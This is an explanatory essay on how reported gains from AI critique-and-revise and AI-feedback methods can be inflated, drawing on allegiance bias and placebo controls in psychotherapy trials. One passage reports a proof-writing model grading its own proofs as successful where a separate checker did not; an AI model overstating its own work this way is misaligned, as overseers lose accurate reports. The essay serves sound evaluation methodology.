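# Allegiance Bias and Placebo Controls in Evaluating AI Self-Critique and Feedback Methods

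## What critique and feedback methods do, and what a reported gain can contain

In a critique-and-revise procedure, a language model (a program that generates text from a prompt) drafts an answer, the same model or another one critiques the draft, and the first model uses the critique to rewrite its answer. In related methods based on AI feedback, a model compares or scores answers, and developers train a model on those judgments instead of human ratings. Two of the best-known papers on these methods, published in 2022 and 2023, reported large gains.

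The sources of such a gain are hard to separate. A revised answer has been through a critique, but it has also used more computation than the draft and had a second pass through the model, and the judge scoring it may favor prose that looks thorough. Psychotherapy researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. People on average feel better at the end of a course of therapy than at the start, but researchers still argue over how much of the change comes from the therapist's particular technique and how much would have happened without it, because of time, attention, or the way an enthusiast for the technique ran the trial.

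### The Self-Refine loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known critique-and-revise method. A single model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and rewrites it, using a separate prompt for each step and no retraining. Each prompt contains a few worked examples. Those in the feedback prompt steer the model towards comments that identify the phrase at fault and propose a concrete change.

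Suppose a building manager asks a model for a short notice saying that the water in Block C will be off on Tuesday from nine until noon. The first call returns a draft: "Please note that water will be unavailable on Tuesday. We apologise for any inconvenience." A second call, with the draft pasted in, returns the criticism that the notice omits the building and the hours, although the request gave both. A third call, with the draft and critique pasted in, returns a notice that includes them. These last two calls make up one round. In the second round the model suggests adding a line advising residents to fill a jug, and in the third it suggests shortening the apology. With one call for the draft and two for each round, *r* rounds take 1 + 2*r* calls, so three rounds take seven. The total amount of text processed grows faster than the number of calls, because each rewriting prompt includes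 every earlier draft and critique.

Madaan and colleagues ran the loop for up to four rounds and compared its output with the same model's answer from a single call. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, the loop scored about 20 percentage points higher on average, but the gains varied widely by task. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4 barely changed, going from 92.9% to 93.1%, and the weaker ChatGPT model's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. On writing a sentence that had to contain 20 to 30 given words, which a program can score, GPT-4 rose from 15 to 45. The largest increase was in dialogue, where GPT-4 rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Those two numbers add up to 100, as shares of a head-to-head vote do, so the 49-point gain means that the revised reply won about three contests in four. The 20-point average mixes such vote margins with plain success rates.

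### Constitutional AI and training on AI feedback

Self-Refine makes extra model calls each time someone asks a question. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had already used critique to generate training data instead. They wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful answers. The method has two stages.

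The first starts from a model trained only to be helpful, which would therefore answer almost anything. Bai and colleagues gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, of which people had written about 42,000 and a model the rest. In their example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app. Given a standing instruction to identify what is harmful in its reply, the model says that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Given a further instruction to rewrite the reply, it advises against the idea for those reasons. Each critique and rewrite follows one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, which together make up the "constitution", and every prompt went through four such rounds. Bai and colleagues then trained a fresh model on the prompts paired with the revised answers, adding ordinary helpful answers so that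 it would stay useful. They did not train it on the critiques, which could therefore affect it only by changing the revisions. For large models, a side test that skipped the critiques found no noticeable difference in the revisions.

In the second stage, the model trained in the first stage writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles, laid out as a multiple-choice question about which answer is less harmful. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label, so a close call might be recorded as 0.6 against 0.4. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these machine comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the first-stage model towards answers that score well. This method is called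 reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Hired raters, who chatted with pairs of models and picked the better reply, judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained with human labels for harm.

Both ideas are still in use, though often in altered form. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and said that Claude uses it to write training conversations and to rank possible responses for future models. The company says its approach has "evolved significantly" since 2023. Much recent work gives the feedback model a rubric, which is a list of criteria with marks for each (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026). In *RARE* (2026), a judge model marks each answer criterion by criterion, and the reward is the total divided by the maximum, so 8 marks out of 10 earn 0.8. During training, new criteria replace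 those that no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

Mathematics has its own variants. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained one model to check proofs and used its marks as the reward for another that writes them. When asked to write a proof and grade it in the same response, the writer tended to claim success where the separate checker did not, so it needed specific training to assess itself honestly. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026), on the search for small programs that run as long as possible before halting, comes closer to the original loop. One model drafts an informal proof, then marks it for correctness and presentation, and any proof short of full marks goes back with the comments.

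### The vocabulary of trials

A randomised clinical trial assigns participants by chance to groups called arms. The treatment arm receives the therapy being tested, and a control arm receives a comparator, such as a place on a waiting list, the usual care or a placebo. A placebo imitates the treatment but leaves out the ingredient that, according to the treatment's theory, causes the benefit. This is simple with a pill but harder with talking therapy. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* points out that a proper placebo for talking therapy would need everything therapies have in common, including a sympathetic practitioner, a believable rationale and some expression of hope, but none of the techniques that distinguish the tested therapy. The benefit those techniques cause is the specific effect, and whatever a procedure without them would also have produced is the generic effect.

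In theory, critique-and-revise improves answers through the content of the critique. The matching placebo is therefore a sham critique, which looks like a critique but contains nothing relevant to the answer being revised. The treatment arm consists of answers that went through the real loop, and the control arm consists of answers to the same questions from some other procedure.

Blinding means hiding who received what from people whom that knowledge might influence. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the standard guideline for reporting trials, traces the practice to Benjamin Franklin, who showed that mesmerism, a fashionable eighteenth-century cure, was a sham by blindfolding people so that they could not tell when he was applying it. Patients, clinicians, outcome assessors and data analysts can all be blinded, and blinding matters most when the outcome is partly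 a matter of opinion. In AI experiments, the obvious candidate for blinding is the judge, the person or model that scores the answers.

Allegiance is a researcher's prior commitment to one of the methods being compared. *The D\*Phase-study*, a trial protocol, describes it as a principal investigator's loyalty to a treatment. The term does not imply misconduct. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* treats it as the ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, strong enough to reduce objectivity somewhat, and the CONSORT document likewise describes a risk of influence, which is not evidence of wrongdoing. For example, a researcher who has spent a year on a revision loop will probably write better prompts for it than for the baseline.

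### Better than the first draft

The main Self-Refine comparison sets a revised answer against what is in effect the loop's own first draft. This is similar to measuring patients before and after therapy, a comparison that clinical researchers have learned to distrust. *Work-focused cognitive behavioural therapy for common mental disorders*, a meta-analysis, reports that psychiatric symptoms improved by 1.04 from before to after therapy, on a scale that divides the average change by the typical spread between patients. That is a very large effect, but the improvement was 0.28 when measured against control groups. People in control groups also improve, by 0.37 on waiting lists and 0.64 in usual care, according to *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*.

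A trial with three arms can show where the before-and-after change comes from. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) pooled 37 trials with 2,900 patients that had compared no treatment, a placebo and an active treatment, most often psychological or physical. On a common scale, untreated patients improved by 0.24, patients on placebo by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01. Spontaneous improvement made up 24% of the change in the treated group and the placebo another 20%, which leaves a little over half for the treatment. Krogsbøll and colleagues suspected that poor blinding had inflated this remaining share.

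Unlike a patient, a draft does not get better while it waits, but regression to the mean can affect the results in both cases. Patients tend to enter trials when their symptoms are at their worst, so their next measurement will probably look better with or without treatment. Similarly, suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any given question correctly, and it gets 40 out of 100 wrong. If a researcher sends only those 40 back, with or without a critique, a fresh attempt will get about 24 right by chance. Madaan and colleagues found that their loop gained more than 5 points on mathematics once an outside source told it which answers were wrong. Some of that gain could come from good revision and some from chance, and comparing the result with the first draft cannot separate the two.

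### Five parts of a gain

For a critique-and-revise method, a reported gain can contain five things:

*reported gain = weak comparator + judge bias + extra computation + generic effect of a second pass + specific effect*

The example below uses invented numbers to show what each term means. It compares five procedures run on the same questions and scored with the same sound, blinded measure.

| Procedure | Sound score |
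|---|---|
| The comparator as the study ran it | 50 |
| A single call, with a prompt as carefully tuned as the method's | 55 |
| Several independent answers at the method's full cost, with one chosen | 61 |
| The full loop with sham critiques | 62 |
| The full loop with real critiques | 66 |

The study's own judge is biased toward revised text and gives the method 70 and the comparator 50, so the paper reports a gain of 20 points. Of those, 5 come from a carelessly chosen comparator, 6 from computation that any procedure could have used, 1 from going over the answer again, 4 from what the critiques said, and 4 from the judge's bias.

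A comparator can be weak without anyone having been careless. In the Constitutional AI study, the comparison model was trained on ratings that tended to reward evasive answers, because raters had simply picked the more harmless reply. For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues instead told raters to prefer the reply that engaged with the request when two replies were equally harmless. The instruction was sensible and they disclosed it, but they suspected that it had lowered the comparison model's score.

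Judge bias can arise even when the judge is a machine with no stake in the result. *Reward Engine* (2026) notes that model judges respond to an answer's position and presentation, and a revision often changes presentation. The extra computation is clear from the number of calls, seven against one. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine as a technique that improves quality by using more computation at the time of answering, letting the model "think twice (or more)".

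The generic effect of a second pass is the component of a gain closest to what a placebo measures, and it can be positive or negative. *Reward Engine* cites evidence that prompting a model again can by itself account for gains that researchers had credited to critique. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a second look at a film-rating task made every model worse, by between 5.1% and 29.2%, while human annotators improved by 17.8%. On two tasks with objective answers, most models changed little or got slightly worse. If the second pass does harm, a method with a real specific effect can still show no gain, because the benefit of its critiques only offsets that harm.

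The five terms in the table add up to 20 whatever the values in the middle rows, because four of them are differences between neighbouring rows and the fifth is the judge's error. The equation therefore doesn't explain how critique works or show that the parts are independent of one another. A critique and a fresh sample may well correct the same mistake, in which case whichever the experimenter adds first is counted as the source of the gain, and a different order of rows would give different amounts.

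Medicine has the same problem when it subtracts the placebo effect from the effect of treatment. In *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) injected a painful salt solution into the jaw muscles of healthy volunteers, with or without a local anaesthetic, and either told them they were getting a painkiller or said nothing. The relief from the hidden drug alone and from the announcement alone added up to about 15% more than the relief from both together. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the gap appeared in the volunteers who responded strongly to the announcement, but it is enough to show that we shouldn't assume drug and placebo effects simply add together. In psychotherapy the overlap may go deeper, since a therapist can deliver a technique only through a relationship with the patient, as *Healing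 in a Social Context* argues.

Unlike a clinician with a patient, an AI experimenter can attach a real critique to one copy of a draft and a sham critique to another, then run both a thousand times from the same starting state. The comparison with medicine is imperfect, however, because much of a placebo's benefit to patients seems to come from reassurance and expectation, which have no obvious equivalent in a language model. A sham critique that helped would have to work in some other way, perhaps just by prompting another attempt.

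The comparison between the two fields is therefore an analogy, and it is useful only if its predictions hold when people test them on models. It predicts that gains will shrink when the baseline uses the same amount of computation and when judges cannot tell which answer is the revision, that sham critiques will produce part of the benefit, and that methods will do better when their inventors test them than when others do. Any of these predictions could be false. Researchers have already run some of the tests. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) gave small code-writing models real test failures in one arm and placebo bullet points of the same shape in another, and had the models try again from scratch in a further arm. Real feedback tied with trying again from scratch.

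## Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy trials

Psychotherapy researchers have long studied the last of these predictions, that methods do better when their inventors test them. The psychologist Lester Luborsky suggested in 1975 that a researcher who believes in one treatment might distort a comparison without meaning to. Since then, reviewers have collected published trials, scored how strongly each trial's researchers favoured a treatment, and found that the favoured treatment did better on average. It is harder to determine how strong this tendency is and whether it is a bias at all.

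### Scoring a researcher's allegiance

Researchers seldom declare an allegiance. *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Maddox and Berle, 2024) cites a survey of 1,198 psychotherapy trials whose coders judged that 793 had an allegiant researcher, but only 25 disclosed it. Reviewers therefore have to infer allegiance, usually by "reprint analysis", which means reading the published article, mainly the introduction and methods, for signs such as an author who invented the treatment, argues for it, or trained and supervised the therapists. They can also read the author's earlier papers, or ask the author or colleagues.

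Maddox and Berle used a seven-item scale. A therapy gains a point if an author developed it or advocates it, and a second if the authors also supervised the therapists, delivered the therapy themselves or had the therapists extensively trained. It gains a point if its therapists had more training or supervision than those in the other arm, and another if its patients had more face-to-face time. It loses a point if the supervisor is not a recognised expert in it, if someone cut or reordered its manual in a way that should weaken the therapy, or if the trial's rules stopped therapists from responding as a reasonable therapist would. Coders score both therapies and subtract one total from the other.

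Suppose a psychologist invents a therapy for panic attacks, trains therapists for three days to deliver it, and supervises them. The comparison group gets relaxation training from therapists who had one afternoon of instruction. Their supervisor has no expertise in relaxation, and they are not allowed to discuss panic attacks with their patients. The new therapy scores 3 for researcher allegiance and relaxation scores −2, a difference of 5, which Maddox and Berle would class as large.

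Much of that score measures how uneven the trial was and reveals little about anyone's beliefs. The new therapy might win just because its therapists were better prepared. The scale deliberately includes items on trial design because allegiance could affect results through the design, but a correlation between this score and outcomes is therefore partly a correlation between uneven designs and outcomes. Other scales focus more on the people involved. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) used a scale from 0 to 5. An author who developed the therapy and also supervised or trained the therapists scores 5, one who only developed it scores 4, and weaker signs of allegiance score 1 to 3. The humanistic therapy review from the previous section, *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of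 the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, combined separate ratings of the researchers, therapists, trainers and supervisors into a total out of 4.

Reprint analysis is also weakened by timing, because authors often write the introduction after they have seen the results. A researcher who began the trial neutral may then seem committed to the therapy. Maddox and Berle describe a 1985 check in which Berman and colleagues compared signs of allegiance in researchers' current and earlier papers and found no significant difference. This is reassuring, but the signs themselves can be ambiguous. For example, Maddox and Berle counted as advocacy a sentence reporting that an earlier trial of the therapy had gone well, which a researcher can write out of loyalty or because the trial did go well.

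### From 69% of the variance to 7%

After scoring allegiance, the reviewer calculates the difference in outcome between the two treatments in each trial and the difference in allegiance towards them, then correlates these differences across all the trials. A correlation (*r*) of 0 means allegiance does not help predict which treatment does better, and a correlation of 1 means it predicts the results perfectly. Squaring *r* gives the "variance explained", the share of the variation in results that the allegiance scores can account for.

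Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, reported the best-known estimate of how strongly researchers' allegiances correlate with trial outcomes. They reviewed 29 studies that compared treatments and rated each researcher's allegiance from the published article, the opinions of colleagues who knew the researcher well, and the researcher's own account. Each measure correlated significantly with the outcomes, and the three together explained 69% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.83. Winter (2010), in the editorial *Allegiance Revisited*, called the paper a classic and noted that differences between therapies may almost disappear once reviewers take allegiance into account.

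The true figure may be lower than 69%. In a sample of 29, three predictors unrelated to the outcome would still explain about 11% of the variance on average in an ordinary regression. That is only a small part of the 69%, so the choice of raters is a bigger concern. The researchers know how their trials turned out, and colleagues who know them well probably do too. Someone whose therapy has just outperformed another in a trial may remember having believed in it all along.

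*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) later pooled 30 meta-analyses of the association between allegiance and outcome, correcting for trials that appeared in more than one. The average correlation was 0.262 (p = 0.002), and the association held across treatments, patient groups and ways of rating allegiance. Squaring the correlation shows that allegiance explained about 7% of the variance in outcomes, a tenth of Luborsky's figure.

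Seven per cent sounds negligible, but it is easy to underrate. A correlation can also be written as a standardised difference, *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups:

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.524 / 0.965 ≈ 0.54

The formula treats the trials as two groups of equal size, one whose researchers favoured a given treatment and one whose researchers did not. The treatment's average result would be 0.54 standard deviations better in the first group. If one trial were picked at random from each group, the trial from the first group would show the better result for the treatment about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

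The standard deviation in this formula measures the spread between trials. Most effect sizes in psychotherapy use the spread between patients, so the 0.54 is not directly comparable with them. If trial results have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the patient scale, for example, the difference associated with allegiance is 0.54 × 0.3, or about 0.16, and differences between established therapies are often no bigger than that.

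### Biased trials or better treatments

None of these correlations shows that allegiance changes results. If therapy A really is better than therapy B, sensible researchers will read the evidence, come to prefer A, and find that A wins in their trials. Allegiance and outcome will then correlate even if every trial was fair. Munder and colleagues call this the "true efficacy hypothesis". *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*, a review of trials for borderline personality disorder, makes the same point about the direction of causality. Berman and Reich, in *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* (2010), likewise distinguish between allegiance as a possible confound and as a proven cause.

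If allegiance only follows real differences in efficacy, as the objection holds, it should predict nothing when treatments work equally well. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* They used trials that compared different versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and regarded these versions as equivalent. Across 29 comparisons from 20 studies, allegiance still explained 12% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.35.

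The argument holds only if the versions are equivalent. If one is slightly better, and the researchers who prefer it have noticed, the result would look the same. There is some support for equivalence, because the results of the 29 comparisons differed little from one another, which also means that 12% of the variance is 12% of a small amount. Still, the true efficacy hypothesis requires that researchers could detect differences between therapies that were barely visible in the pooled data. It seems more likely that their preferences had some effect on the results.

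A harder version of the objection is that an inventor may get better results because she delivers her own therapy very well and has trained her staff well, in which case her patients' improvement is real. But the trial has then compared her therapy at its best with a rival that may not have been delivered as well, and a clinic that adopts the therapy without her may not see the same advantage. The result is misleading for anyone choosing between the two therapies, though whether to call this bias is partly a question of definition.

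In an earlier paper, *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), Munder and colleagues investigated how allegiance might influence results in 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or PTSD. They rated the quality of each comparison on features such as random assignment, outcome assessment, the number of patients per therapist, and whether the two arms were balanced. They also rated the "conceptual quality" of each therapy. The humanistic therapy review uses that term for whether a therapy is genuine, based for example on an established psychological approach or a manual and delivered by someone trained in it. A supportive chat that a researcher devised as a foil for the main treatment would score poorly.

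Quality could matter in two ways, and both were tested. It might moderate the link between allegiance and outcome, making it stronger or weaker. It might also mediate the link, if allegiant researchers run poorer comparisons and those comparisons favour their therapy. The link was stronger in the lower-quality studies. Differences in conceptual quality also mediated it, which suggests that researchers tended to compare their preferred therapy with a less credible version of the alternative, which then did worse. A mediation analysis of published trials can't prove this, because researchers' allegiances weren't randomly assigned, but it does describe a plausible way for allegiance to affect outcomes without any dishonesty.

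Maddox and Berle mention other ways allegiance could affect results, including choosing a weak rival treatment, assigning the more skilled therapists to one arm, and leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Some trials have the same therapists deliver both treatments so that differences in skill cancel out, but Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013), in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*, point out that those therapists may prefer one of the treatments. Trials designed this way can therefore still be affected by allegiance.

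### Where the effect is concentrated

Most of the work described so far compares one therapy with another. Dragioti and colleagues asked whether allegiance also matters when researchers compare a therapy with a control condition. They took 30 meta-analyses, containing 240 trials, from the Cochrane Database, a large collection of systematic reviews. Within each meta-analysis, they divided the odds ratio from trials with an allegiant author by the odds ratio from trials without one. For example, a result of 1.3 would mean that if a therapy doubled the odds of recovery in trials without an allegiant author, it multiplied them by 2.6 in trials with one.

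The average was 1.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.66. Dragioti and colleagues describe this as an inflation of about 30%, though that figure applies to the odds ratio. It corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.15 in patient outcomes. Allegiant trials had larger effects in 18 of the meta-analyses and smaller effects in the other 12. The analysis excluded another nine reviews because every trial in them had an allegiant author. Without non-allegiant trials for comparison, nobody can tell from the published trials in those areas how much of the therapy's apparent effect is due to allegiance.

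The subgroups are more informative than the average, although some of them are small:

| Trials compared | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Author developed the therapy and supervised or trained the therapists | 2.39 | 1.15 to 4.99 |
| Weaker signs of allegiance only | 0.64 | 0.31 to 1.30 |
| Nobody checked how faithfully therapists delivered the therapy | 1.54 | 1.01 to 2.35 |
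| Somebody did check | 0.99 | 0.62 to 1.56 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.07 | 0.85 to 1.34 |
| Supportive therapy or counselling | 1.44 | 1.01 to 2.05 |

The ratio of 2.39 corresponds to about 0.48 on the patient scale, a substantial effect. It comes from only six meta-analyses and the interval is very wide, but it fits the idea that allegiance has the most influence when the inventor also controls how the therapists work, and that enthusiasm alone may matter less. Trials with only weaker signs of allegiance, such as an author who had trained or supervised the therapists but had not invented the therapy, showed no inflation and may even have shown the reverse.

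Checks on how the therapies were delivered, known as treatment integrity checks, also seem to matter. The confidence intervals for 1.54 and 0.99 in the table overlap a good deal, so the difference would not be convincing by itself. But when Dragioti and colleagues tested six features of the trials together, integrity checks were the only one that significantly accounted for the differences between meta-analyses (p = 0.042). Their rating of overall study quality made no difference. Quality did make a difference in the 2011 analysis by Munder and colleagues, but the two groups measured it differently. Dragioti and colleagues used the Cochrane reviewers' general risk-of-bias ratings, which cover problems such as poor concealment and missing data, while Munder and colleagues included the balance between the arms and the quality of the therapies themselves.

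### Mixed and negative results

Mindfulness training is one of the clearer examples of a therapy whose apparent advantage depends on who tests it. An earlier meta-analysis had found that it outperformed other active treatments, except evidence-based ones. Goldberg and Tucker's *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders* coded the researchers' allegiance in that meta-analysis's 60 comparisons, which had 5,627 participants. Mindfulness had an overall advantage with an effect size of 0.13, and the advantage was larger where the researchers favoured it. Where they had no allegiance, or were equally committed to both treatments, there was no evidence that mindfulness was better. After Goldberg and Tucker controlled for allegiance, the results no longer depended on whether the comparison treatment was evidence-based, so the difference found earlier may have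 been due to the researchers' allegiance.

Maddox and Berle found no such pattern for cognitive processing therapy, a structured treatment for PTSD. In the 17 trials that compared it with another active treatment, the therapy's advantage rose by 0.07 for each extra point of allegiance, but the confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.19) included zero. They concluded that there was no evidence that allegiance had unduly influenced this literature, and that readers can therefore be more confident that the benefits come from the therapy.

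That second conclusion is too strong for 17 trials. The average difference in allegiance was 0.88 points, and the therapy's average advantage was 0.25. At 0.07 per point, allegiance would account for about 0.06 of that advantage, but at the top of the confidence interval it would account for about 0.17, or two thirds. The data are therefore consistent with no effect or a large one. Maddox and Berle themselves warn that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. They scored an item on the allegiance scale as zero when an article lacked the necessary details, as many did, which narrowed the range of allegiance scores and made any effect harder to detect.

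A much larger set of trials gives a similar slope. Sanders's doctoral thesis, *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel* (2026), analysed 165 randomised trials that compared therapies head to head, with 13,370 participants. At the end of treatment, the difference between two therapies grew by 0.05 for each point of imbalance in allegiance, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.09. The scoring differed from that in the cognitive processing study, so the two slopes are only loosely comparable. But a slope of this size can be detected statistically across 165 trials and would be very hard to detect in 17.

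The thesis has an important limitation as evidence of bias because, in this part of the analysis, Sanders recorded only the size of the gap between therapies. The result shows that therapies differ more when allegiance is lopsided, but not that the favoured therapy did better. When Sanders took the direction into account, in comparisons of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) with other kinds of therapy, allegiance did not predict the outcome.

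Studies have repeatedly found little or no allegiance effect for CBT. Dragioti and colleagues found almost none. Maddox and Berle describe a 2010 meta-analysis by Tolin in which CBT kept its advantage after controlling for allegiance. They also describe a 1995 study of cognitive therapy for depression by Gaffan and colleagues, in which allegiance could predict half the variation in outcomes in trials from before 1987 but had no strong effect in newer trials. This may be because allegiance matters most when a therapy is new and its inventors and their students run many of the trials, and matters less as outsiders take it up. Dragioti and colleagues similarly suggest that CBT researchers have gained experience and design better trials, though the quality ratings in their study did not differ between types of therapy.

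Two other recent reviews are just as mixed. In the humanistic therapy review (2025), most of the 50 studies showed no allegiance to the humanistic arm, which was often a control, and only about half of the humanistic treatments counted as genuine versions of the therapy. Allegiance made a significant difference to two of the five outcomes tested, but not to the primary outcome, symptoms at the end of treatment. On that outcome, rival therapies beat humanistic therapy by about 0.32 where researchers had an allegiance against it and by about 0.13 where they had none or the reviewers could not tell, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.144). At follow-up the corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.16, and the difference was just significant (p = 0.044). With so many moderators tested, one result at that level is weak evidence, although the two estimates point the same way. The review also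 notes that its trials had to meet fairly high methodological standards, which could have limited the influence of allegiance.

Systemic therapy treats a person's problems as part of a family or other set of relationships. *Is there an allegiance bias on the efficacy of systemic therapy?* (Braus, Flückiger and Gräfenkämper, 2026) reports that allegiance played a role in trials with children and adolescents, while in trials with adults the general risk of bias mattered instead.

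Direct experiments on allegiance are rare. Maddox and Berle cite a 2011 trial by Wilson and colleagues that ran at two sites whose researchers had declared different allegiances. Outcomes did not differ between the sites. A single trial can't overturn a correlation found across dozens of meta-analyses, but this one shows that a researcher's preference does not always affect the results. One possible reason is that both sites worked within the same trial, whereas researchers who design their own studies have far more freedom to choose the rival treatment and decide how much training its therapists get.

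### The allegiances of the reviewers

Reviewers can also have a stake in the answer. In their 2013 overview, Munder and colleagues rated whether the meta-analysts believed in allegiance bias, and found that this belief was related to the size of the association they reported. According to a 2016 blog post on the paper, *allegiance effects*, researchers who believed in the effect were more likely to find it. The post adds that no one with different expectations had yet repeated the overview.

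This finding both weakens and supports the evidence for an allegiance effect. If believers overestimate the association, the pooled figure of 0.262 is probably too high, and its exact value depends on how many of the 30 author teams were believers. Sceptics could equally have underestimated the association. But the finding itself looks like an allegiance effect in a setting with no patients or therapists, so better training or a more committed therapist can't explain it. Meta-analysts control which trials to include, how to score an ambiguous sentence in an introduction, and which analysis to report. The true efficacy hypothesis also has a counterpart here, since some meta-analysts may have become believers because their own data showed the effect.

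Coding trials without seeing the results removes one of these opportunities. Two members of Dragioti's team independently scored each trial from its introduction, methods and reference list, without looking at the outcome, and agreed on 216 of the 240 trials.

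## How AI researchers' choices can favour their own method

An AI experiment leaves at least as much to the researcher's discretion as a psychotherapy trial does. The same person usually writes the prompts for both arms, decides when revision stops, chooses how long to spend tuning each method, and picks the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that go into the paper. Any of these choices can favour the researcher's own method.

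### A requirement missing from the first prompt

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran a Self-Refine test in which a model writes text using 20 to 30 given words and is scored on the share that appear. The original first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use every word, but the feedback prompt asked it to look for missing words, which it then added when rewriting. The model therefore got a clear statement of the task only in the second call, and any improvement due to that statement was counted as a benefit of revision.

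Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a reasonable paragraph that included all of the words.

| First prompt | One call | After revision (seven calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, published scores | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| With the added sentence | 81.8 | 75.1 |

In the rerun, adding the extra sentence to the prompt raised the single-call score by 28.8 points, while the seven-call revision loop with the old prompt had raised it by 8.1. Once the first prompt stated the task properly, revising the answer lowered the score by 6.7 points.

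In the building manager's notice described earlier, the request contained the missing hours, so the model could find them with a careful second look. Here the experimenters supplied the missing requirement themselves, and only in the feedback prompt. Another user's loop would help in the same way only if that user also wrote the requirement into the feedback prompt, and putting it in the first prompt would be simpler.

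The numbers in the table are less stable than they look. The same prompts produced a gain of 23 points in the original study and 8 in the rerun, possibly because the model had changed. Huang and colleagues also improved the first prompt but left the loop's prompts unchanged. A feedback prompt written for drafts that miss half the words may work badly on drafts that miss a fifth of them, and a better one might have kept the score at 81.8. Researchers who doubt a method can put too little work into it, just as its supporters can with the baseline. In separate experiments on reasoning, though, Huang and colleagues tried three feedback prompts on each of two models, and accuracy fell with every one.

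### Using the correct answers to decide when to stop

Some published self-critique loops check the answer key after each round and stop as soon as the answer is right. Only wrong answers are revised, so the score cannot fall. Huang and colleagues ran such a loop for up to two rounds, then ran it again without the key.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised twice, no answer key |
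|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Without the answer key, every gain becomes a loss. The largest gain, 13.9 points for GPT-3.5 on the common-sense questions, can also mostly be reproduced without any critique. Each question has five options. If the model picked a new option at random whenever it learned that its answer was wrong, in the first round it would correct a quarter of the 24.2% it had missed, and in the second a third of the rest, or about 6 points each time. Its accuracy would reach 87.9%, compared with 89.7% for the real loop.

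The drop to 41.8% should also be read with caution. In the review prompt, GPT-3.5 was told to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some, and a model that accepts this will abandon correct answers. When Huang and colleagues told the newer GPT-4-Turbo that its answer could be correct or incorrect, its score fell from 84.0% to 83.0% after two rounds.

Consulting the answer key is sometimes realistic. A programmer who has written tests can tell a model whether its code passes them, and the model can use the result in ordinary work. But someone who already has the answer to a maths question doesn't need the model. Huang and colleagues complain that some papers mention their use of correct answers only in less prominent sections, so readers may think the model achieved a result alone when it depended on the key.

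### How often these conditions occur

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for such problems in the research published up to May 2024. They checked whether each study had started from the "best-possible" first answer, meaning one written with as much effort and information as the later revision.

Kamoi and colleagues' table of representative studies includes five that reported success with prompting alone. Two of these, RCI and Reflexion, relied on the correct answers. Self-Refine and the revision stage of Constitutional AI started from weak first prompts. Some of Self-Refine's first prompts, Kamoi and colleagues found, included worked examples with the wrong labels, while its prompts for revision were sound. The remaining study, on Chain-of-Verification, used tasks such as naming politicians born in New York, where the model can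 check each name separately. They concluded that no major study had shown a model correcting itself on general tasks with feedback from prompting alone under fair conditions.

The figure of four out of five comes from a handful of prominent papers, so it can't serve as a rate for the field. The criticism of Constitutional AI is also weaker than the others. Bai and colleagues needed harmful drafts to turn into training data, so their first prompt was weak only if the question is whether critique beats a plain instruction to be harmless, which is a reasonable question but not the one they set out to answer.

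Besides using unequal prompts, researchers can give the revising step tools or training that the first answer didn't get. RARR, a method for correcting factual errors, searches the web when it revises an answer but not when it writes the first one, so an improvement may show only that searching helps. Welleck and colleagues trained the correcting model more heavily than the model that wrote the drafts. Comparisons like these can show that a complete system produces good answers, but not that revising improves a first answer written with the same tools and training.

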